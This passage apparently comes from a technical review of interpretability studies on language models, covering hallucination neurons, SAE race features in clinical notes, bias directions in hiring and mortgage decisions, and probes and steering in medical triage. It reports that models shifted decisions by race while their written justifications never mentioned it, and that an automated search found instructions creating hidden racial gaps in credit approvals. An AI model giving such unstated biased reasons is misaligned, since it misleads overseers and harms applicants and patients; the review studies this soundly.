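| Correlation | Do the selected neurons have close substitutes? | More than about 30% have a correlation above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | 19 of 22 neurons |
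| Resampling | Does the method select the same neurons from resampled data? | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| L1 and L2 | Do both penalties favour the same neurons? | Less than 50% in common | 0 to 25% |
| Intervention | Does changing these neurons do more than changing random ones in the same layers? | No clear difference | See below |
| Other data and models | Do the same neurons turn up again? | Overlap near zero | 0 to 0.29 between datasets |

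The overlap of 0.45 under resampling represents more agreement than it may suggest. For example, two sets of nine neurons that share six contain 12 different neurons, so their overlap is 6/12, or 0.5. If the sets are of equal size, an overlap of 0.45 means that about 62 percent of the neurons in one set also appear in the other, though both are drawn from a pool of 348,160. The method finds a real pattern, but its list of neurons changes noticeably with the data.

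Some of the 19 substitutes in the correlation check may be poor ones, because a correlation of 0.7 means that two neurons share about half of their variation. Removing the selected neurons and retraining the detector would show whether the others can replace them. Even so, the correlations and the random subsets in Llama are together strong evidence that H-neurons are representatives of larger groups.

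A few neurons did recur across datasets. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 was on Gemma's lists for both TriviaQA and BioASQ, and on MedGemma's list for BioASQ. Researchers can look for the same neuron again because its position in the model is fixed, whereas SAE features depend on the seed. Nobody has yet silenced this neuron alone.

### Silencing the neurons

If H-neurons cause errors, silencing them should make a model more accurate and strengthening them should make it less accurate. Cavus and colleagues tested this on 500 held-out questions with five seeds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

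| Model and questions | H-neurons silenced | Unchanged | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 47.2 | 49.6 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 47.7 | 48.6 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

Silencing the H-neurons slightly lowered both models' accuracy. Cavus and colleagues treat the drop as support for the original causal claim because it is statistically significant. But if these neurons caused errors, silencing them should have raised accuracy, and doubling them lowered accuracy too. The significance test also compares silencing the H-neurons with leaving the model unchanged, so it can't show that they matter more than random neurons. In Gemma, silencing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 points for H-neurons.

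Two choices in the method could explain why accuracy fell when the neurons were silenced. Gao and colleagues kept only neurons with positive weights, which are more active in wrong answers. Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, so their sets may include some that are more active in correct answers. They also marked refusals as incorrect, so accuracy would fall if silencing made the model decline more often, as the over-compliance theory predicts. Counting refusals and wrong answers separately would test that. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge a third possibility, that the intervention simply damaged the models' general abilities.

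Two other attempts found no useful effect. Vaddi and Vaddi silenced H-neurons in three models, and the rate of wrong answers rose by 0.19 percentage points, well within what chance could produce. Vankadaru and colleagues tried targeted steering with the most predictive neurons, a difference of means and the main direction of variation, and found no significant advantage over controls in any of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Some of these tests included fewer than 50 hallucinated answers and could have missed a modest effect, but stronger steering did not help either.

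The citation study is the main exception. Chen and colleagues (not the HalluSAE team) used an elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties, to cope with correlated neurons. They ran it on 20 random halves of the data, kept the neurons selected in more than 60 percent of the runs, then discarded any with negative weights. This left 30 to 224 neurons for each field of a reference, out of 1.77 million in Qwen2.5 32B. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron met these criteria.

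Silencing the neurons for titles raised the share of correct titles from 76.3 to 82.8 percent, and silencing those for authors raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5 to 23.7 percent. Quadrupling the activations of the title neurons reduced correct titles to 4.7 percent. These effects are in the expected direction, unlike those in Gemma. However, silencing the neurons for years and venues made those fields less accurate, and silencing those for identifiers barely changed the accuracy of identifiers.

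Each condition covered only about 100 references, so the gain for titles is about six or seven titles. Silencing random neurons lowered title accuracy by 16 points, which is surprising for so few neurons in such a large model. This drop also makes the targeted result look better by comparison. Across the five fields, the advantage over random neurons narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.062). The researchers used only ten of their 50 topics for this experiment, so running it on the other 40 would be a straightforward way to test whether the improvement is real.

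## A race feature in models that read clinical notes

A model can also go wrong by relying on information that should not affect its answer, such as a patient's race. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found an SAE feature in Gemma 2 that responds to mentions of Black identity, but also to cocaine use and incarceration. When they strengthened this feature, the model judged patients very differently, but removing it did little to reduce racial bias on real hospital notes.

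### Finding the feature

The researchers took discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital, from an older release of the MIMIC records. They ran one summary for each adult who identified as Black or White through the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection, converted the middle layer's activations into about 16,000 features. The researchers kept each feature's highest activation in each note.

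They then trained a linear probe with an L1 penalty to predict race from these numbers. In both models, the feature with the largest weight was one for African-American ethnicity. This feature alone distinguished Black patients' notes from White patients' notes with an AUROC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model.

Only 4.3 percent of the notes mention race, but how much of the feature's AUROC those mentions could explain depends on whose notes contain them. Suppose the feature responded only to explicit mentions of Black identity. If these appeared in 4.3 percent of Black patients' notes and in no others, the AUROC would be about 0.52. If one patient in ten were Black and all the mentions were in their notes, 43 percent of those notes would contain one, and the AUROC would be about 0.72. Testing the feature only on notes that never mention race would show whether it detects race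 from other words.

Some of the passages that activated the feature most mentioned preterm labor or gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy), which are more common among Black patients. Others mentioned incarceration, cocaine, gunshot wounds or a fight with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature that activated on a similar mixture of passages in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

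The same mixture appeared in two model families, so it is less likely to be an accident of one dictionary or seed. However, the researchers looked only at the strongest examples, so we don't know how often the feature is active on mentions of cocaine or prison in ordinary notes.

### Labels for medical text

The existing feature labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website whose examples are mostly general text. Many were misleading for hospital notes:

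| Label from general text | Label from clinical notes |
|---|---|
| Vehicle maintenance and repairs | Medical procedures or replacements, often of valves or other devices |
| Highway development and improvements | Blood flow, dialysis and access to blood vessels |
| Items and services that need stock management | Scheduling, communication and discharge |

The "vehicle maintenance" feature was active on heart-valve replacements and tube changes, and the "highway" feature was active on "bypass". The old labels were partly right but too narrow, because they described examples from one kind of text. The first feature, for instance, seems to respond to replacing parts of any kind. The new labels would be just as misleading in a repair manual.

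Llama 3.1 70B wrote the new labels from clinical passages that did and didn't activate each feature. Ahsan and Wallace don't report how much better these labels predicted a feature's activity than the old ones. Some of the new labels still needed correction by hand. For example, a feature labeled as Russian ethnicity or language was active on mentions of any ethnicity.

### The belligerence test

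To find out whether the race feature affects answers, the researchers took 500 summaries of hospital stays. They asked the models to state the patient's race, say whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and explain why. They then repeated the questions with the feature strengthened:

$$z'_r = z_r + \alpha\, z_{\max}$$

Here $z_r$ is the race feature's activation and $z_{\max}$ is the highest activation of any feature on the same input. The researchers chose $\alpha$ on 100 other summaries, favoring values that produced many "yes" answers without garbling the text. For comparison, they did the same with features for White identity.

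| Model | Feature strengthened | Change in "yes" answers | Answers that named that race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Black | +51 points | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | White | −1 point | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Black | +80 points | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | White | +9 points | 100% |

These very large effects show that the feature can influence a judgment about a patient, but it is less clear that race alone caused them. The same feature responds to gunshot wounds and prison, so strengthening it may have suggested violence directly as well as leading the model to describe the patient as Black. In the 9B model, "yes" answers rose by 80 points although only 78 percent of answers described the patient as Black, so the model must have begun calling at least a few patients belligerent without describing them as Black. Adding "African-American" to the summaries and repeating the question would isolate the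 effect of race.

The comparison with White identity is also imperfect because it used features from later layers, and in the 9B model $\alpha$ was 15 times as large. The researchers couldn't find a suitable feature in the middle layer, where the candidates also responded to phrases such as "white blood cell". A random feature in the middle layer would have been a useful additional control.

None of the models' explanations mentioned race. In one example, the 2B model's original output was that the note didn't mention race and the patient was not at risk. With the feature strengthened, the model identified the patient as African American, answered "yes" to the risk question, and listed stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication as reasons. But the model had to answer before giving reasons, so the reasons could not have affected the answer.

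A hiring study gives better evidence about written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had commercial models reason before deciding whether to interview a candidate. Even when interview rates differed by race or gender, no justification mentioned either. This was also true for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed.

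### Invented patients and real notes

Ahsan and Wallace first tried to reduce bias in a simple task. They asked the models to invent a patient with a given condition, 500 times per condition, and counted how many were Black. They then either added an instruction to avoid stereotypes or set the race feature to zero.

| Condition | Model | Unchanged | With instruction | Feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
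| History of cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation reduced the share by 34 points on average, while the instruction reduced it by 18. The researchers had chosen conditions that strongly activated the feature, which favored ablation. They also treated a lower share as better without saying what the share should be, although two of the conditions are more common among Black patients.

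The more realistic tasks used real patients' records. The researchers wrote either "African-American" or "White" into each record and asked the models whether the patient was at risk of one of the same three conditions. They also used Q-Pain, a set of written cases in which every patient should receive pain medication. They measured how much a model favored "yes" over "no" by subtracting the pre-softmax score for "no" from the one for "yes". The racial gap is this difference for the Black version minus the difference for the White version.

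| Task | Model | Racial gap | Change in yes–no difference after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 0.18 | 1.1% |
| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | 0.01% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 2.9% |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% |

All five gaps were statistically significant. A gap of 0.15 multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 1.16, and a gap of 0.51 multiplies them by about 1.67. The smaller model was more likely to recommend pain medication for Black patients, and the larger model was less likely to.

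For the ablation, the researchers added other features related to race or ethnicity, for a total of seven in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model. The last column gives the change in the models' scores, not the share of decisions that changed. It is also a poor measure of bias. If the yes–no difference is 5.1 for a Black patient and 4.9 for a White one, setting both to 5.0 would eliminate the bias while changing each score by only about 2 percent.

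The racial gap is a better measure, but ablation barely changed it either. Ablation reduced the gap by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension, and had no effect on the other three tasks. Ablating features in five layers at once did not change the yes–no scores more than ablating them in one layer. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tasks. For cocaine abuse, this instruction overcorrected and made the models more likely to answer "yes" for White patients. Ahsan notes in Northeastern University's *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs* that an instruction improves the chances of an unbiased answer but can't guarantee one.

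Changing the race in the text changed the scores, so the models were using race. Since ablating the race features hardly changed this effect, most of race's influence must reach the answer another way. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is concentrated in a few features when a model invents a patient, but spread out and mixed with medical concepts when it reads a long note. Attention may also have copied information about race to other tokens before the middle layer, where the ablation began. Gender may be easier to isolate. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues found gender information highly concentrated in the MLP layers of three open models and could reliably change it. Steering has also failed to correct errors in medical triage.

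The feature would also be of limited use as a warning to doctors, because its activation shows that information about race is present, not that it affected the recommendation. In the realistic tasks, ablating any one race feature changed the yes–no difference by at most about 0.07. These results give little support to Ahsan's description, in Northeastern University's article, of an active race feature as a sign that race is informing the output.

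### A race direction that reduced bias in hiring

Karvonen and Marks found the opposite with instructions and internal edits. Four anti-bias instructions worked well on simple hiring prompts but failed when the prompts included realistic details about an employer. Adding information from Meta's careers page increased the gap in Mistral Small 24B's interview rates from 2 to 11 percentage points in favor of Black candidates over White ones. Wherever bias appeared, it favored Black and female candidates.

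To remove it, they used differences of means for race and gender. Instead of setting an activation's projection onto each direction to zero, they set it to $m$, the midpoint between the two groups:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d - m)\,d$$

In the earlier example with French and English sentences, the average projections were 7.8 and 2.8. This edit would give every sentence a projection of 5.3, which is closer to ordinary values than zero is. Setting the projections to zero left Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

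The researchers applied the edit to every token at every layer. The remaining bias was usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. They had derived the directions from artificial prompts, but the edit also worked on résumés where the only hint of race was a college, such as Howard or Georgetown. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points in two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the two Gemma 3 models.

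This success may be due to the hiring task, the larger models or the method. A difference of means combines everything that consistently separates the groups, whereas a few SAE features may capture only part of it. Applying the same edit to Ahsan and Wallace's clinical tasks would help identify the reason. The edit may not transfer between prompts, however. According to Karvonen and Marks, the edits to race representations in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) reduced bias by only about 50 percent in two smaller models and transferred poorly between prompt templates.

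### Direct and indirect cues

Clinical notes can also indicate race without naming it, for example by recording that a patient needs a Spanish interpreter. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) compared such indirect cues with direct ones in Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences from MIMIC notes in which annotators had marked both kinds.

They trained separate probes on direct and indirect cues, then looked for feed-forward neurons in the last four layers whose vectors pointed along each probe's directions. To interpret a neuron, they checked which words its vector made more likely. Neurons for direct cues mostly promoted racial terms such as "Asian" and "African", while those for indirect cues promoted places and nationalities, such as "Caribbean" for Black patients and "Moscow" for White ones. The association with Moscow reflects the data, because Russian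 was the most common language recorded for White patients. One neuron for Black identity in Qwen promoted "racist", "Harlem" and "segregation".

The two sets of neurons overlapped only partly, so removing a feature for the term "African-American" could leave much of the racial information in a note untouched.

Hu and colleagues also asked the models to guess patients' race from indirect cues. Llama labeled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The researchers then made selected neurons strongly suppress the words they usually promote. Doing this to neurons for direct cues corrected all of the tested errors in Qwen, about 80 percent in Llama and 75 percent in Mistral. Changing neurons for indirect cues had less effect, even in Llama, where those for Asian identity had been more active.

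This is weaker evidence of a correction than it appears. The experiment tested only White patients whom a model had mislabeled as Asian or Black, and there were only three possible answers. Suppressing the word "Asian" in the last few layers leaves "White" as one of two options, so the model could correct some of these errors without interpreting the cues any better. Testing the same edit on Asian patients would show how many new errors it creates. The experiment also concerns only guessing race, so it doesn't show that these neurons affect diagnosis or treatment.

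### Credit decisions without a race feature

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) of the Bank of England looked for hidden racial bias in Gemma 3 12B's mortgage decisions. They gave the model 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. It approved 27.1 percent of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.3 percent of those with White-associated names.

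The model's activations still differed between the versions with White-associated and Black-associated names. The researchers averaged this difference at each layer and added multiples of it to the activations for applications with White-associated names. Adding 40 times the average difference in layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all of 32 approvals into denials. Shifting the activations for applications with Black-associated names in the opposite direction had little effect.

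The result shows that this direction can change decisions, but not that it normally does. The natural difference is about 1 percent of the activation's size, while the strongest push was about 40 percent. A control using differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect, but those differences were also much smaller, and the researchers don't report scaling them to equal length. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering was most effective on applications with Black-associated names, so the direction of the effect also varies between models.

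A test with ordinary text gives better evidence that names can influence decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann had another model search for instructions that would create a racial gap without mentioning race. The most effective one told Gemma to favor applicants whose name and region suggested "social credibility". Gemma then approved 37.6 percent of new applications with White-associated names and 10.0 percent of those with Black-associated names. The two most effective instructions told the model to consider names, while the other two created gaps of only about 8 and 2 points.

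The researchers then used SAEs of about 16,000 features at four layers to search for the racial information. They ranked features by how much their activity differed between the two sets of names, after accounting for income, credit score and other application details. None of the top features had a recognizable racial meaning.

### What a failed search does not prove

Someone who had seen only the SAE results might conclude that Gemma 3 ignores race. But the names did affect its activations, and under some instructions its decisions. A simple calculation shows how a search can miss such information. Suppose the difference between two groups has length 1 and is spread equally over 25 perpendicular features. Each feature then changes by only 0.2, because

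$$25 \times 0.2^2 = 1$$

If unrelated details make each feature vary by 0.3, none of the 25 will stand out, but a difference of means can still recover the whole direction. Ablating nine features would leave the other 16 and 80 percent of the difference's length, which may be why removing several race features had so little effect on the clinical notes.

The dictionary may also be too small to give race its own feature, as Tripathy and Buckmann suggest, though Ahsan and Wallace found a race feature in different models with dictionaries of about the same size. The results may differ because race was sometimes stated in the hospital notes but could only be inferred from names in the mortgage applications. A feature might also be active on the applicant's name but not on the last token, where the model makes its decision.

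Even a dictionary that contains a race feature can give a misleading negative result. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes how a specialized feature can absorb a more general one, as happened with words beginning with "s". For example, a feature for Haitian patients might encode that a patient is Black while the general feature does not activate. Someone checking only the general feature would then miss the patients whose race the model had inferred most specifically.

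## Missed emergencies in medical triage

In research on triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, urgency is easy to read from a model's activations, but the model's advice often doesn't reflect it. This is the opposite of the problem with race features, where a search can miss information that affects a model's answers. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Interpretability without actionability* that a model can detect nearly every hazard internally and still miss more than half of them in its answers. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) asked in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* whether the answer format causes some of the misses. Both studies give good reason to distrust a single measured miss rate, but their evidence about what the models detect internally is much weaker.

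### The 53-point gap

Basu and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 short cases. Physicians wrote 200 of them, and the other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. Three physicians judged that 144 cases contained a hazard, such as an allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs, and that the other 256 were benign. Qwen wrote free-text advice for each case, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the advice contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this count, Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45 percent, and raised false alarms on 40 benign cases.

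The researchers also averaged Qwen's activations over all tokens in each case and trained a linear probe at every layer to separate hazards from benign cases. The best probe, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.982 on held-out cases. They subtracted the sensitivity of 0.451 from this AUROC and reported the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen's knowledge and its actions.

The subtraction mixes two kinds of quantity. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases, while sensitivity also depends on the score needed to raise an alarm. Suppose four hazards score 9, 8, 6 and 5, and four benign cases score 4, 3, 2 and 1. The ranking is perfect, so the AUROC is 1. If only scores above 7 raise an alarm, the sensitivity is 0.5. Subtracting gives a gap of 50 points, although both numbers come from the same detector. *GrandGuard* (2026), a benchmark of chatbot safety for older people,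 at least uses two fractions, subtracting the share of a model's responses that are safe from the share of prompts that it labels unsafe.

The probe's accuracy allows a fairer comparison. It classified 96.25 percent of the 400 cases correctly, making 15 errors. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, the probe detected 129 of the 144 hazards, or 90 percent. Qwen detected 45 percent, so the gap is still at least 44 points.

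Much of the gap in sensitivity comes from the list of phrases. Qwen often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the program didn't recognize. With a broader list, Qwen's count rose from 65 hazards to 105 (73 percent of the total), and the gap fell to between 17 and 27 points. The original list also contained only phrases about seeking care, although 21 of the hazards concerned privacy.

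### What a case's source reveals

The probe may also have learned to recognize where a case came from. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages. Imagine a detector that gives every physician-written case a score of 1 and every real message a score of 0. It ranks a hazard above a benign case when the hazard is physician-written and the benign case is real. When both come from the same source, they tie, which counts as half:

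$$\frac{132}{144}\cdot\frac{188}{256} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{132}{144}\cdot\frac{68}{256} + \frac{12}{144}\cdot\frac{188}{256}\right) = 0.673 + 0.152 \approx 0.83$$

An AUROC of 0.83 is therefore possible without any medical information. The probe must have used more than the source, because a rule that called every physician-written case a hazard would make 80 errors instead of the probe's 15. But much of the other information it used could have come from the vocabulary. At layer 0, the start of the network, a probe already had an AUROC of 0.964 and made only 18 errors. The averaged activations there record little more than which words the case contains. The later layers, where Qwen might work out that a combination of symptoms is dangerous, added less than 0.02 to the AUROC.

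A high probe score here is thus weak evidence that Qwen had recognized the danger. Two simple checks would be to test the probe only on physician-written cases and to compare it with a word-counting classifier.

### Four attempts to correct the misses

Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of getting the models to detect hazards they had missed. One used Steerling-8B, a model that routes computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, which users can turn up or down. Before the intervention, Steerling had detected 51 of the 144 hazards. The other three used Qwen. The table shows how many misses each intervention corrected and how many correct detections it lost. The Steerling figures cover only the physician-written hazards.

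| Intervention | Misses corrected | Detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, 20 hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, 20 random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, 20 SAE features held at a set level | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, direction at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen, direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
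| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Qwen, direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing Steerling's hazard concepts did no better than changing random ones. Both changes had surprisingly large effects, given that nearly all of the concepts were already close to zero. The most likely explanation is chance, because Steerling seems to have sampled its answers randomly. If it flagged each hazard independently with its usual probability of 36 percent, running it again unchanged would correct about 30 misses and lose about 30 detections.

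For the SAE test, Basu and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on Qwen's middle layer and found 3,695 whose activity differed between hazards and benign cases. They held the top 20 at their average level in cases where Qwen caught the hazard, then at twice that level. Neither setting corrected a missed hazard or caused a new miss, and changing random features had no effect on detection either. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change.

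This null result is weak evidence about SAEs in general. The training data consisted of 62,662 activations from the same 400 cases, fewer than four for each feature. By comparison, SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had learned only a small share of their eventual features after training on 5 million tokens. Qwen's SAE also averaged 1,455 active features per token, when 32 to 150 is common, so the researchers changed only about 1 percent of the active features. They had chosen features that were more active on hazards than on benign cases, so on a missed hazard these features may already have been near the level the researchers set them to.

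The lack of any effect is also suspicious, because the researchers passed the activations through the SAE, and its imperfect reconstruction would normally change at least a few answers. They don't report checking how much the edit altered the activations that later layers received.

The remaining two methods, which Basu and colleagues call activation patching and truthfulness separator vector steering, are nearly the same. Both steer the last token along the difference between the mean activations for hazards Qwen caught and those it missed. The researchers chose layer 22 for activation patching by using the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to activations from earlier layers to rank possible next words. They tracked six words, including "ambulance" and "911". For hazards that Qwen caught, these words had an average rank of about 13,000 in a vocabulary of 152,064, even at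 the final layer. Such ranks are expected because the model uses the last token of the prompt to predict the first word of the answer, and advice rarely starts with "ambulance".

At a strength of 1, the layer 23 direction did no better than a random one. At 5, it corrected ten more hazards than it lost, while the random direction lost six more than it corrected, so the effect probably depends on which direction is used. The best result came at 10, but the researchers did not test a random direction at that strength because they reached their four-hour limit on computing time.

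It also needs a test on new cases, because Basu and colleagues computed the direction from the same 144 hazards they used to measure its effect. And they don't report how steering affected the 256 benign cases. A model that flagged every patient would correct all 79 misses and lose no detections, so without knowing the number of false alarms, we can't tell whether steering improved Qwen's judgment or made it more cautious about everyone.

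The researchers take the four results as a sign of "fundamental limitations" in steering. That conclusion is too strong to draw from one undertrained SAE, one test that may mostly reflect random sampling, and one direction whose results were still improving at the highest strength they tried. Steering is often unreliable, but it has improved diagnoses in other experiments.

### Letters and free text

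A model can also appear to miss an emergency because of how researchers ask for its answer. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's consumer health tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52 percent of emergencies. The test prompts required it to answer with one of four letters and discouraged clarifying questions.

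Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, gave five commercial models an asthma emergency 25 times in each of two formats, one requiring a letter as the answer and one allowing free text. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models chose emergency care in 0 to 24 percent of letter runs and in every free-text run. Two Claude models chose it in every run of both formats. The effect depended heavily on the prompt. With the original study's exact prompts for asthma and for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 32 versions and Claude Opus 4.6 in 16.

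To look inside the models, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues turned to Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B. They used 60 cases from the ChatGPT Health benchmark and asked for an answer either in free text or as a letter:

- A: monitor the problem at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency room now

Both prompts in each pair contained the same patient description, and the letter version added 50 to 60 tokens of instructions at the end. Half of the cases had two acceptable answers. The researchers also put the options in all 23 other possible orders. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

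| Model | Letter, original order | Letter, other orders | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0 | 69.8 | 71.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7 | 76.3 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.0 | 75.4 | 68.3 |

Asking for a letter made the smallest model less accurate and the other two more accurate, although the difference for Qwen was only four cases and could easily be due to chance.

### Why the effect changes sign

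In 14 cases, Gemma 3 4B was right in free text but wrong when answering by letter, and in 13 of these it chose B when the answer was C. When the options were shuffled, the model picked its original recommendation 64 percent of the time and its original letter only 22 percent of the time, slightly less than the 25 percent expected by chance. This rules out a preference for the letter B or the second position as the explanation, and shows that Gemma was choosing mainly by content. With the options rearranged, its accuracy was about the same as in free text, so something about the original arrangement led it toward less urgent care.

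The larger models' letter answers were still 5 to 7 points more accurate than their free-text answers after the shuffles. Gemma 3 12B gave the right letter but the wrong free-text advice in six cases, and the reverse in none. In five of the six, the free-text advice was off by one level of urgency. Four other free-text answers depended on information the patient hadn't given, such as a blood pressure reading, but the judges counted these as correct, so they don't explain the difference in accuracy.

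Scoring may explain some of the difference between formats. A letter needs no interpretation, but a free-text answer counted as correct only if two judge models both read it as an acceptable recommendation. The judges disagreed about five of Qwen's answers, while its scores in the two formats differed by only four cases. The small Gemma had trouble with one arrangement of the options, whereas the other models more often chose a neighboring triage level in free text, at least according to the judges. There is thus no single format effect that grows or shrinks with model size.

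### Where the two formats differ

Fraile Navarro and colleagues compared two explanations. The representation-shift hypothesis is that the instructions change how the model represents the patient's case. The output-mapping hypothesis is that the representation stays the same, but the format changes how the model turns it into an answer.

In each model, the researchers found three SAE features that were active on medical text but not on questions about topics like cooking or travel. These features were about equally active in both formats and nearly always peaked within the patient description. The researchers also trained probes on SAE features to identify the 28 cases for which emergency care was an acceptable answer. The table gives AUROC for letter and free-text prompts.

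| Model | On the case (letter / free text) | On the last token (letter / free text) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 / 0.962 | 0.871 / 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.836 / 0.796 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.525 / 0.485 |

The agreement between formats in the first column gives little support for output mapping because it was almost inevitable. In these models, a token can receive information only from earlier tokens. The instructions came after the case, so they could not affect the activations on the case's tokens. When the researchers looked only at those tokens, random features were as stable as medical ones, apart from rounding errors. They acknowledge that the design guarantees some of this similarity. Testing the representation-shift hypothesis properly would require putting the options before the case and repeating the urgency probe.

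The scores may also be too high. The benchmark consists of 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one of which includes findings such as test results. The researchers tested the probe on each case after training it on the other 59, which always included the other version of the same scenario. The probe could therefore score well by recognizing the scenario. Leaving both versions out of the training data would fix this.

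The last token is more informative because the model's answer starts there. Urgency was harder to read at that point in both formats, so this can't explain why the formats produced different answers. In Qwen, the probe did no better than chance, yet the model chose the correct letter 75 percent of the time. Information about the case must have reached the answer in a way the probe missed. This may be because the probe used SAE features, and the Qwen SAE's reconstruction error was about 34 percent.

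### What the attribution result can show

The three medical features were inactive on the last token of the letter prompts in all 60 cases. To see which features favored which letter, the researchers projected each feature directly onto the model's final matrix, as in HalluSAE. Features that were most active on text after the case, mostly the instructions, accounted for 93 percent of the total effect in Gemma 3 4B and 92 percent in Gemma 3 12B, while the three medical features accounted for none.

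The total effect doesn't measure whether a feature helps decide between the letters. Suppose one feature adds 2 to the scores of all four letters and another adds 0.5 to D alone. The first accounts for 8 of the 8.5 points, or 94 percent, but only the second can change the answer. In Gemma 3 12B, features that peaked on the case contributed 8 percent of the total effect but 23 percent of the chosen letter's lead over the runner-up.

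The categories are also broad. A feature that meant "this patient needs the emergency room" but became active only when the model was about to answer would count as peaking after the case. The figure of more than 90 percent therefore does not show that the model ignored the patient. The projection also leaves out the later layers, which is a weakness of HalluSAE's projection too.

Changing the activations had little effect on the answers. In Gemma 3 4B, the researchers removed the three features most closely aligned with the difference between formats, and separately steered against the average difference. At most two of 60 answers changed, and both stayed within the acceptable range. Unlike Basu and colleagues, the researchers checked that removing the features had altered the activations. But the strongest steering vector was only about 7 percent as long as an activation, so stronger steering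 might have changed more answers.

### Describing activations in English

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also used a natural-language autoencoder, a method that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed at Anthropic and described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Like an SAE, it compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is English text. One copy of the model receives the activation in place of a word and writes a description. A second copy reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate. Because accurate reconstruction doesn't require readable text, the developers first train both copies on summaries and then penalize the first copy for drifting too far from that style.

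For Gemma 3 12B, all 60 descriptions of the last token of the case were mainly about medicine. On the last token of the letter prompt, all 60 were mainly about a quiz with lettered options and only secondarily about medicine. That token therefore still carried medical information, even though the three medical features were inactive. The researchers didn't produce descriptions for the last token of the free-text prompt. Those might also have been mostly about the format of the conversation, so the shift away from medicine may not be specific to letters.

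The descriptions often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specifics, which supports the triage study's use of the descriptions, since its judges graded only the main subject. Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, which is that a description can contain enough information to reconstruct an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does. For example, "quiz with lettered options" might be enough to identify the last token even if something else determines the answer.

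A description can also leave out something important. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that some information was easier to recover from earlier layers than from the layer the autoencoder was trained on. With longer training, the descriptions revealed less about how a model had solved a mathematics problem, even as reconstruction continued to improve.

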